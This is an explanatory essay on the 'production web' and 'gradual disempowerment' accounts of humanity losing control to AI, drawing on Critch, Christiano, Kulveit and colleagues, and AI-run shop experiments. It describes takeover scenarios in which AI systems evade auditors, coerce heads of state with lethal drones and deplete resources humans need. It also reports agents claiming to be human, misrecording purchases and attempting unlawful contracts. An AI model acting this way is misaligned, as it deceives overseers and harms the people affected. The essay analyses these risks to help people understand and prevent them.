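# The production web and gradual disempowerment: accounts of losing control to AI without a single hostile system

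## What it means to lose control with no single culprit

Gradual disempowerment and the production web are two accounts of how humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) even if no AI system, company or government tries to take it. The older account, the production web, comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells short stories about companies that hand their work to software, trade mostly with one another and eventually use up things people need to stay alive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they depended on people to run, and that AI could end that dependence.

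In the more familiar story of AI takeover, one very capable system, or several acting together, acquires goals that its makers did not intend, behaves well until it is strong enough, and then seizes power. This story has an identifiable culprit and a particular time when control is lost. It also suggests a remedy: find the bad system before it acts, or build it so that it never goes bad.

Neither account requires a single hostile system. A retailer lets software choose its suppliers because its rivals already do and their costs have fallen. A ministry lets a model draft regulations because the drafts arrive sooner. A lonely man prefers a companion program that never loses patience with him. Each choice is sensible on its own, but over the years such choices leave people with less and less to decide, and eventually they cannot reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this requires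 no "coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. Critch describes humanity being destroyed by many agents, "no one of which was primarily causally responsible", though each played a significant part.

### Alignment, and how many parties it involves

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation to AI by whether it involves one or many humans and one or many AI systems, listing humans first. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or one institution organised well enough to act as one, hands a task to one AI system. Alignment in this setting, called single-single alignment, is the simplest case. In "multi/multi" delegation, many people hand tasks to many systems.

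The difference matters because aligning each system with its user does not ensure a good outcome overall. Suppose a shopkeeper's purchasing program is aligned with the shopkeeper and always finds the cheapest honest supplier. Ten thousand such programs can still drive the last supplier who employs people out of business, which few of the shopkeepers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore use "alignment" more broadly to mean how well a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and apply it to economies and governments as well as software. In this sense, a country's economy can be misaligned even if every chatbot in the country is aligned.

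Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk concerned the single/single case, with one human stakeholder and one AI system. They doubted that this case would last long, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories would have reason to build their own.

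They did not conclude that a world of many parties must end badly. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, in which governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their bad precedent was the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from trading algorithms that competing parties had released into the same market. They did not predict which precedent AI would follow, but argued for working on the problem beforehand. This is a modest claim, and the two later accounts go further.

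### One power or many, fast or slow

In a unipolar scenario, one state, company or AI system gains a decisive lead over everyone else. In a multipolar scenario, several powerful actors remain and have to compete or bargain. The classic AI takeover is usually unipolar. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many interacting AI systems, firms or states produce together.

"Take-off" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something that transforms the world. A fast take-off lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Speed is separate from the number of powers involved, so Critch sets the two out in a grid of four boxes. His stories fill both multipolar boxes, the ones with more than one power. Most of them unfold slowly, but in one variant the economy goes from the release of some bargaining software to factories spreading over the planet in little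 more than a year. "Gradual" in the 2025 paper likewise means that there is no sudden leap or coup, not necessarily that people will have a long time to react.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Critch and Krueger considered only extinction because, they argued, it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees it is bad. Kulveit and colleagues also count permanent disempowerment, even if people live comfortably. The disagreement here is partly about values. Someone could accept every causal step and still reject the word "catastrophe" because they think a comfortable life under systems that no human steers would be acceptable.

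The two outcomes may also be hard to separate. People need a lot of land, energy and material to flourish, and a population without influence might lose its share. ARCHES makes a related argument from human fragility. People need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines need much less, so an unstoppable process that changes the planet is likely to push conditions outside that range eventually unless someone has taken great care to prevent it.

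Official definitions of "loss of control" fit these accounts awkwardly because they concern whether anyone can still govern particular AI systems, individually or in groups. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, defines loss of control as AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that the result need not be extinction but could be a dystopia or the complete marginalization of humanity.

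Critch's automated companies would probably meet the 2026 definition by the end of the story. Gradual disempowerment might not, because every off switch could still work even if no firm or ministry could use one without unacceptable losses. According to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the same report lists loss of control among malfunctions and puts labour markets and human autonomy under a separate heading, systemic risks. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe falls under both headings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to their view. It notes that existing work often doesn't say what being in control consists of, and argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without AI gaining it.

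### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape over about nine years, much of it on blogs and forums. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy" in which companies run themselves and sell to one another. On 17 March 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published an essay on how control might slip away without a sudden coup. ARCHES followed in June 2020 and listed the economic displacement of humans among dangerous social conditions. Critch's post of 31 March 2021 credits both Alexander and ARCHES. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, and Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, was one of its six authors. It cites Alexander, Christiano and ARCHES, and takes the production web from a later restatement. It also refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary pressure as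 an existential risk.

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then software replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and an algorithm replaces the chief executive, all of which is good for profits. An automated fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the system grows without serving anyone.

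Alexander then argues against this scenario. Two companies could in principle form a closed loop, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using mining robots to get steel. But the first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones to companies that sell to humans, and so on, and humans ultimately own the shares. He therefore saw no reason for anyone to pay to set up a loop that serves no one. He thought it could happen only by accident, or through small errors that build up over a hundred layers of suppliers. As a real example of an accident, he cites two pricing algorithms that bid a book on fly genetics up to more than $20 million. He also doubted the scenario because he expected a superintelligence to emerge in a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around lesser systems. Critch's main addition, five years later, was a motive for every step along the way, since a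 company that does not automate loses to one that does.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, sets aside the image of a powerful, malicious system that catches its creators by surprise. The first half of the essay, which he calls going out with a whimper, argues that trial and error works well only for goals that someone can score quickly. It is easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime. Machine learning makes trial and error vastly more powerful, so it widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. In this scenario, companies pursuing profit drift towards manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while people notice and correct the measures. Later, correcting them becomes too complicated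 for humans and is left to machines that optimize some measure of their own. States that try to slow the process fall behind. Christiano expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

The second half, "going out with a bang", is closer to the older story of a hostile AI. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. If many such systems operate throughout the economy, a war or serious cyberattack could be the first time humans cannot recover if they all fail at once. The systems would then have no more reason to cooperate. This account has many culprits, but they need not have conspired.

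Readers disagreed at once about how different this was from a takeover. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the wording misled people into thinking no robot armies seize control, when the story does end with AI commanding military force. Christiano conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state, and that the whimper might last only a year or so before something more violent. He had focused on it because he thought it was the last period in which people could still act. Shulman also thought the middle ground was unstable, because people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything.

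This objection applies to more than Christiano's essay. If Shulman is right, a slow loss of control is either reversible or soon followed by an ordinary takeover, and it needs no separate theory. Critch and Kulveit's group could reply that Christiano was describing what happens if "intent alignment" fails, meaning that the systems are not trying to do what their operators want, whereas their own accounts are meant to hold even when the systems are trying to do so.

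ARCHES also explained how an economy without people could lead to human extinction. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations, perhaps founded by idealists who want more transparency in finance or manufacturing. If such corporations spread into mining, oil and forestry and can sustain one another, humans have nothing to offer them in trade and so no leverage over what they do with the planet. No single team would have built that economy, so no one in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

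### Stories and claims

The two main texts present the idea in very different forms. Critch tells one story several times with different details, such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether companies abandon the banks or the banks automate themselves. The ending stays the same, which leads him to the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues regardless of who performs the steps. He deliberately offers no solution. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims in an academic paper, apply them to the economy, culture and the state in turn, and close with proposals for measuring and slowing the process.

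Stories like these can show that an outcome doesn't require a villain. They are weak evidence of how likely it is, because a writer can make every version end the same way. An argument laid out as explicit claims is easier to test, because a critic can attack its weakest premise.

Much depends on what drives the process. Alexander could find little besides accident, Critch points to competition, and Kulveit's group adds that society would stop depending on people. If the driver is weak, or if governments can weaken it by law, the loss of control stops early. Whether aligned AI would prevent the outcome matters as much, because anyone who expects obedient systems to warn their owners and help them reach agreements can answer most of the argument. It is also unclear who would lose power. "Humanity" could mean most people, with a few owners or officials still in charge, and that would be a power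 grab with identifiable culprits. People might also see the loss of control coming and stop it, as governments did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, unless the early years look so prosperous that few want to.

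## The production web story

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes how competition drives events from an office software product to human extinction. The other versions of the story reuse most of the steps in the slow version, 1a.

### Version 1a: from office software to extinction

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows, messages and office relationships, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff almost entirely, even when two employees are in conflict. The managers choose to do this themselves, and it raises profits and reduces their workload, but they lose first-hand knowledge of why the firm does what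 it does.

The software then spreads through nearly every industry and takes over some chief executives' jobs. This time boards decide whether to adopt it, and they have less freedom than the managers had. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions falls behind, so a board with doubts can act on them only by giving up business.

The most automated firms have faster turnaround, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively, so they form a small economy among themselves. Critch places it in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can keep operating with no input from companies outside the group, which Critch calls a production web. Because the web doesn't need human suppliers, they can no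 longer get a hearing by refusing to deal with it.

One member company writes an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots do everyone's work at most of these firms, and the staff leave with very generous retirement packages. Those firms then have no workers who could strike or blow the whistle, and none who know how the plant works.

The companies then switch to purely digital currencies, because they negotiate at machine speed and waiting for banks with human managers wastes time. This deprives regulators of evidence, since auditors have no payments in ordinary money to trace and cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply.

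The companies' low prices help protect them from antitrust suits. American antitrust law relies on a consumer welfare standard, under which courts consider whether a company's conduct harms consumers, typically through higher prices or lower output. Firms with falling prices and rising output are hard to sue under that standard. Board members are still nominally in charge, but they can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

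Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives do not include human survival. By then their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Once the companies no longer have to appease anyone, less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, are gradually depleted until everyone has died.

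People make the important decisions only up to the retirement packages, while every visible sign of trouble comes later.

### Version 1d: the same ending in little more than a year

The fast version starts with a fictional company, CoinMart, that wants people to use its new digital currency, GasCoin. The company gives away software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals, email the people involved and take a cut through contracts that execute automatically.

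| Time | What happens in version 1d |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases GasCoin and the bargaining software |
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are at work |
| Day 60 | Dozens are |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can deal reliably with human institutions, including the stock market |
| Days 90–100 | Anonymous news sites run by DAOs begin to leak true information that makes companies readier to sign deals with them |
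| Day 150 | DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company |
| By month 6 | Construction begins on mines and well-defended industrial sites |
| Months 6–12 | A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market builds free houses and robotic farms |
| Start of year 2 | A DAO brokers nuclear disarmament, and three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories |

The DAOs gain goodwill by building houses. A team of ten carpenters with robots can finish a house in six hours, and 100,000 carpenters worldwide build 10,000 houses a day, or one per team. By the end of month 12, as robots replace the carpenters, the rate reaches 100,000 a day. Homeowners get free cars and yachts so that they won't push for regulation. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

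The disarmament deal is harder to fit into an account with no hostile system. A DAO sends lethal drones to some heads of state to encourage them to comply. Most people would call that a seizure of power, and the DAO would be an obvious culprit. Version 1a has no comparable moment, so it is the better test of whether humanity could lose control without a hostile system.

The three factory-building DAOs divide the planet, and the space above it, into conical sectors. Each of their "factory-factories" takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day until its resources run out. If one starts alone, and it and all its descendants keep building, the total multiplies by six each day. After ten days there would be 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, some 50 million of them built on the tenth day. That is about one for every two and a half square kilometres of land on Earth. Two days later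 there would be about 15 per square kilometre.

Changing these details changes the number of factories but not the conclusion. If each factory builds for one day and then shuts down, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, working factories after ten days. If each new factory starts building as soon as it is finished instead of the next day, the total doubles every 4.8 hours and grows 32-fold a day.

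The speed depends on many assumptions. The six hours cover only assembly, so the parts must already exist, and the factories must mine and smelt the ore and make the parts, including chips, fast enough to keep up. Every new site must have ore and power as good as the last, and nobody can interfere. Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could really happen. If the number of factories doubled once a year, it would take about 26 years to go from one to 60 million, which is closer to the pace of version 1a.

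Whatever the pace, the story reaches its ending only if AI can run firms, those firms trade without people, machines can make their own inputs, and regulation fails.

### Can AI run a firm?

The best-documented attempts to have AI run a business began with a small fridge in the San Francisco lunchroom of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems run businesses, supplied the equipment. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. Claudius lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

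The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers, went better. Claudius ran on newer models and now had a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item, though a person still had to approve purchases. It also had an AI boss, a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Cash may even have been a hindrance.

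*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, doubted that humans could do much better than AI at running vending machines. Andon Labs had by then moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and setting these up went surprisingly well. The café's lead agent advertised for baristas, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating.

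Day-to-day operations have gone much worse. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee said this happened because old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. In a trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, another agent lost track of orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

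Both businesses have also done poorly financially. The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000, and by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. In November it still had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded sales. The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months, according to a report by SFGate, a local news site, summarized in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The SFGate reporter found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

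It is also unclear how much the AI decides. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the shop's manager, an agent called Luna, has authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, claims dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. The SFGate reporter thought people still had to rubber-stamp all of them, and a clerk described Luna as little more than "an AI that has a checklist". In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself, according to Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey (2026), *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed it and carried it out.

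None of this looks like the start of version 1a, where automated firms win because they are better at business. But a café is an unusually hard test because it depends on footfall and manual work, and Andon Labs set out to remove human decision-makers, not to find the most profitable mix of people and AI. In Critch's story, the pressure on human-run firms starts earlier, when ordinary companies hand management to software and keep their other staff. The shops are weak evidence against that stage, though they are better evidence that AI cannot yet keep most small businesses going by itself. Petersson put the time to full replacement at zero years for vending, perhaps two for something like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. These are guesses, and his company has an interest in them. In September 2026 it announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously, as a research preview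 with a waiting list.

### Trade with no person on either side

AI agents can already do business with each other. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, say crispy flautas and live music, and an order that missed any of them was worthless. The researchers scored each purchase as

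utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items and added up the scores to measure consumer welfare.

When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total welfare. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did worse but still beat two simple rules (picking at random among businesses with the right items, and picking the cheapest without checking amenities). Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

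Every model favoured the first proposal it received, which is the result most relevant to Critch's story. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. In version 1a, fast turnaround helps automated firms pull ahead. If buyers behave like these models, every seller has a reason to take slow humans out of the process. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be less biased toward the first offer.

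Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

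Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some participants had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker. Yet participants rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The stakes were small and the participants were volunteers from an AI company. Still, people who got worse deals could not tell from the results, and the boards are in roughly the same position late in version 1a.

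In both experiments, real or simulated people provided the preferences and were meant to receive the goods. The production web requires long chains of trade with no human customer at the end. The closest Project Deal came to this was when an employee jokingly told an agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and the agent chose 19 ping-pong balls.

Payment is less of an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues mention a protocol for payments by agents that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on cryptographically signed "mandates", which are records an auditor could check. Digital money doesn't necessarily hide transactions either. Bitcoin publishes every one, though not the name behind each account. Critch's auditors would lose track only if the firms chose a currency that conceals transactions, or traded in such volume that nobody could follow.

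### Machines that make their own inputs

Of the four conditions, this one has the most effect on whether people still have any leverage. Scott Alexander describes a closed loop of steel and mining robots, but a real mining robot also needs motors, bearings, lubricants, cables and chips. A web that makes 99% of what it uses has to buy the other 1%, and whoever sells it can stop selling. Critch doesn't address this difficulty, because his precision manufacturers can already build almost anything when he introduces them.

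None of the experiments comes close to a production web. People stocked Claudius's shelves and delivered its goods. Andon Labs hired baristas and shop staff because, as Petersson joked, "There's no API for a coffee maker", meaning no software interface through which a program could operate it. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. An IntuitionLabs profile of Andon Labs describes a benchmark called Butter-Bench, on which AI systems performed far worse than humans at running robots, held back by poor coordination and spatial reasoning.

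All of this concerns robots and software in places built for people. A factory designed around machines avoids much of the problem, so a clumsy automated shop assistant is weak evidence of what an automated steelworks could do. A production web can also get a long way before it can run without people, by paying them to do its physical work. Version 1d includes such a stage, with 100,000 carpenters, and Andon Labs' businesses depend on human workers now. As long as a web needs these workers, they can refuse to work.

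### Regulation that fails

Regulators can still find someone responsible for an AI-run business. Swedish labour inspectors, among the strictest in Europe, examined the Stockholm café and passed it. At the San Francisco shop, the staff work for Andon Labs, not for Luna, and have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so a wronged employee can sue an ordinary company.

Inside the firm, the check on AI agents is often a human bystander. In Project Vend, an engineer offered the AI agent Claudius a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and another agent, Seymour Cash, were both ready to sign, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each. Cash called it off after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage,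 until someone objected. Both plans were stopped because a person knew the law or looked it up, and Version 1a of the story removes those people. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI systems that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

The consumer welfare standard would protect the companies less than Critch's story requires, though, because it matters in antitrust cases. Laws on land use, water rights, pollution, tax and property do not depend on whether goods are cheap. To use up farmland, the companies would have to buy it or take it illegally. Version 1c adds countries that relax their rules to attract the companies, but version 1a relies mostly on regulators who cannot keep up.

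Some parts of the physical ending are also more plausible than others. Industry could outbid farmers for land and water, which are already scarce in many places. But oxygen makes up about a fifth of the atmosphere, and Critch does not say what would use up so much of it.

### Why the firms would want production at all

The story's biggest gap is the firms' motive. Critch writes that each company's aim "could loosely be described" as maximizing production in its sector, though its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that its makers tuned for productive business practices during the early software boom. But ordinary firms make things to sell at a profit, and a steelmaker with no buyers cuts output. If the web's firms were still earning money for shareholders, their output would have to end up as something that some people wanted, even if only a few rich ones.

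He could mean that training went wrong. Software that learned from productive firms might go on raising output even when no owner gained from it. Each company would then have an alignment problem of the familiar kind, and better-aligned management software would fix it. Or he could mean that competition causes the outcome. Every firm might serve its owners faithfully, but firms that reinvest everything would grow faster than firms that pay dividends or leave farmland alone, until the reinvesting firms owned nearly everything. On this reading, no firm has to value production for its own sake. In Version 1a he does not say which he means, and much of the dispute over the story depends on the answer.

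The story's lavish retirement packages are also hard to reconcile with competition. A firm under enough pressure to replace all its managers would seem to have little money to spare for such packages, and rivals that paid less would gain on it. Version 1d is more plausible on this point, because other DAOs subsidise the free housing to improve their public image.

So far, the AI-run shops offer a little evidence that such firms would pursue something other than output. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. Anthropic suspected that the models' training to be helpful was the cause, because they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour Cash, which Anthropic introduced to pressure Claudius with targets such as selling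 100 items in a week, came closest to Critch's picture. It signed off one message with "Build the empire," but it also tripled the number of refunds.

Critch seems to be right that an AI-run firm gets much of its character from how people trained the model, whatever its owners write in the instructions. So far, training has produced firms that are easy to take advantage of. For his story to end as he describes, competition would have to replace these firms with tougher ones, and that has had little chance to happen while Anthropic and Andon Labs cover the losses.

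## Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch treats the companies in his story as replaceable. If one goes bankrupt or refuses to automate, others take its customers and the economy keeps automating. This makes the production web a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a concept he illustrates in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a group of people walking to a restaurant.

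The walk is robust because it recovers from disturbances. If one walker wanders off, the rest keep going and she hurries to catch up. The walk is agent-agnostic because the roles don't belong to particular people. Whoever is in front chooses the route, the others follow, and they may change places several times on the way.

Critch argues that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going, because the friend would otherwise have to break with everyone else. He suspects the same holds for some of the ways AI could lead to extinction. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop the process, and may even be harder than changing how society is organised.

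The walk is easy to stop, though. It continues if one person wanders off, but a phone call saying the kitchen has closed would end it at once. So calling a process robust means little without naming the disturbances it can survive.

### The control loop

Critch reasons that a process that recovers from disturbances probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. When a group walks together, a straggler sees the others getting ahead and speeds up. In the production web, the loop is competition. A firm with higher costs than its rivals loses sales and then investors, until it copies the rivals or shrinks. Unlike a thermostat, competition has no setting at which it stops. It keeps favouring faster and cheaper production, and Critch counts humans among the slower methods it eliminates.

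As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 firms start at the same size, and 90 automate their management while ten refuse. If the automated firms grow by 10% a year and the others don't grow at all, the holdouts' share of output falls from 10% to about 4% in ten years and to under 2% in twenty. The result is the same whichever ten firms refuse. But if automation adds only one percentage point of growth a year, the holdouts still have about 8% after twenty years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much a firm loses to competitors by keeping people in charge, which Critch does not estimate.

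Critch avoids describing the loop as an agent. He puts "care" in quotation marks when he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" which jobs go first. He offers an informal definition for readers who want to think of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) as an agent made up of other agents, but he advises against using it. Treating a market as if it had its own plans would bring back the single hostile system that his account is meant to do without.

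### Changing who does what

Critch argues for robustness by substitution, giving the steps to different people or machines and keeping the ending.

In version 1b, AI automates engineering before management. Software companies sell coding assistants, and engineers find they can leave their projects almost entirely to these tools. Even some chief technology officers lose their jobs. Firms then use the coding software to build negotiating software, because they need to make deals faster. Later, one firm writes a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The story then continues as in version 1a.

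Version 1c changes what banks and regulators do. In 1a the companies abandon the banks, and auditors lose the trail of payments. In 1c some banks automate themselves to cope with the transactions, and the companies stay with them. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax the rules to attract the companies, and exports and living standards in those countries boom. Stricter countries relax their rules too or decline in importance. When worried citizens ask for the companies to be shut down, governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

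Variant 1c is more informative than 1a. The regulators in 1a fail because secrecy keeps them from seeing what is going on, whereas in 1c they have much better information but competition between countries still keeps them from acting on it. If 1c is plausible, disclosure rules alone would not be enough.

### Flash wars

Critch applies the same method to war. In his "flash war", two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems automatically retaliate with full force. In the other, officials watch the systems' output and are under public orders to do the same. A system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and in both versions everyone dies. Critch attributes both outcomes to deterrence, in which each side answers a threat of destruction with another.

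He accepts that this is also an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm can kill everyone only if both sides have already promised to respond with annihilation. He also thinks a slow war may be less likely than a flash war to end in extinction, because people have more time to propose peace. It could still end that way if both sides reluctantly kept building robots to kill each other's citizens.

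The real history of deterrence fits the example only in part. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. A system that launched missiles on every warning would have behaved differently, so it mattered who filled the role. Critch's two versions end the same way because he assumes that the officials follow their orders, which makes them interchangeable with machines.

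Yet the two superpowers went on deterring each other after 1983 much as before. Deterrence was a robust process, but whether it led to catastrophe depended on one man's judgement. In the production web, competition might likewise persist whoever takes part, while people in the right positions might still prevent a catastrophic outcome.

### Two explanations and their remedies

Critch offers two ways to explain a catastrophe like the production web. One focuses on the many agents, including firms, officials and AI systems, that each played a significant part, though none was the main cause. The other focuses on competitive pressure to produce more, which excluded people gradually, first from control of the world and then from existence. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other.

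Those who focus on agents would try to give every one of them a strong preference against marginalising or killing off humanity, while those who focus on the pressure would try to lower it to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. Critch wants both, but adds that nobody has yet worked out what level would be tolerable in a given industry, or what evidence would convince its firms that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

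Both remedies have to reach nearly everyone, or the firms and countries that hold out will grow at the others' expense, as in 1c. Lowering the pressure has an advantage, since a rule can bind firms whose values nobody has managed to change, but it depends on firms and governments being able to negotiate such a rule.

### Where the concept comes from

Much of the idea predates the term "RAAP". Sociologists call a social arena a "field" when they explain people's behaviour in it more by the surrounding structure than by free choice or chance. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people produce a desired result. In Critch's account, mechanisms cause fields, which in turn cause RAAPs. On this view, preventing a dangerous RAAP is a problem of designing better rules.

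Critch also draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book about why complex technologies fail. Perrow wrote about tightly coupled systems, in which one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Critch adds that building such a system can itself be a RAAP, because engineers often fix the problems caused by one tight coupling by adding another.

The most closely related idea is "structural risk". Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that by dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, analysts had looked only at the last step in a long chain of causes. They compared this to blaming an avalanche on whatever set it off without asking why the slope had become so steep. Their central assumption is that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same.

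Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off under pressures that better software would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

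*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 essay co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, describes RAAPs as essentially the same idea as structural risk. The essay treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. Uber's self-driving car crash was partly an accident and partly a result of incentives, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. Critch goes further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe by asking what loop keeps the bad incentives in place.

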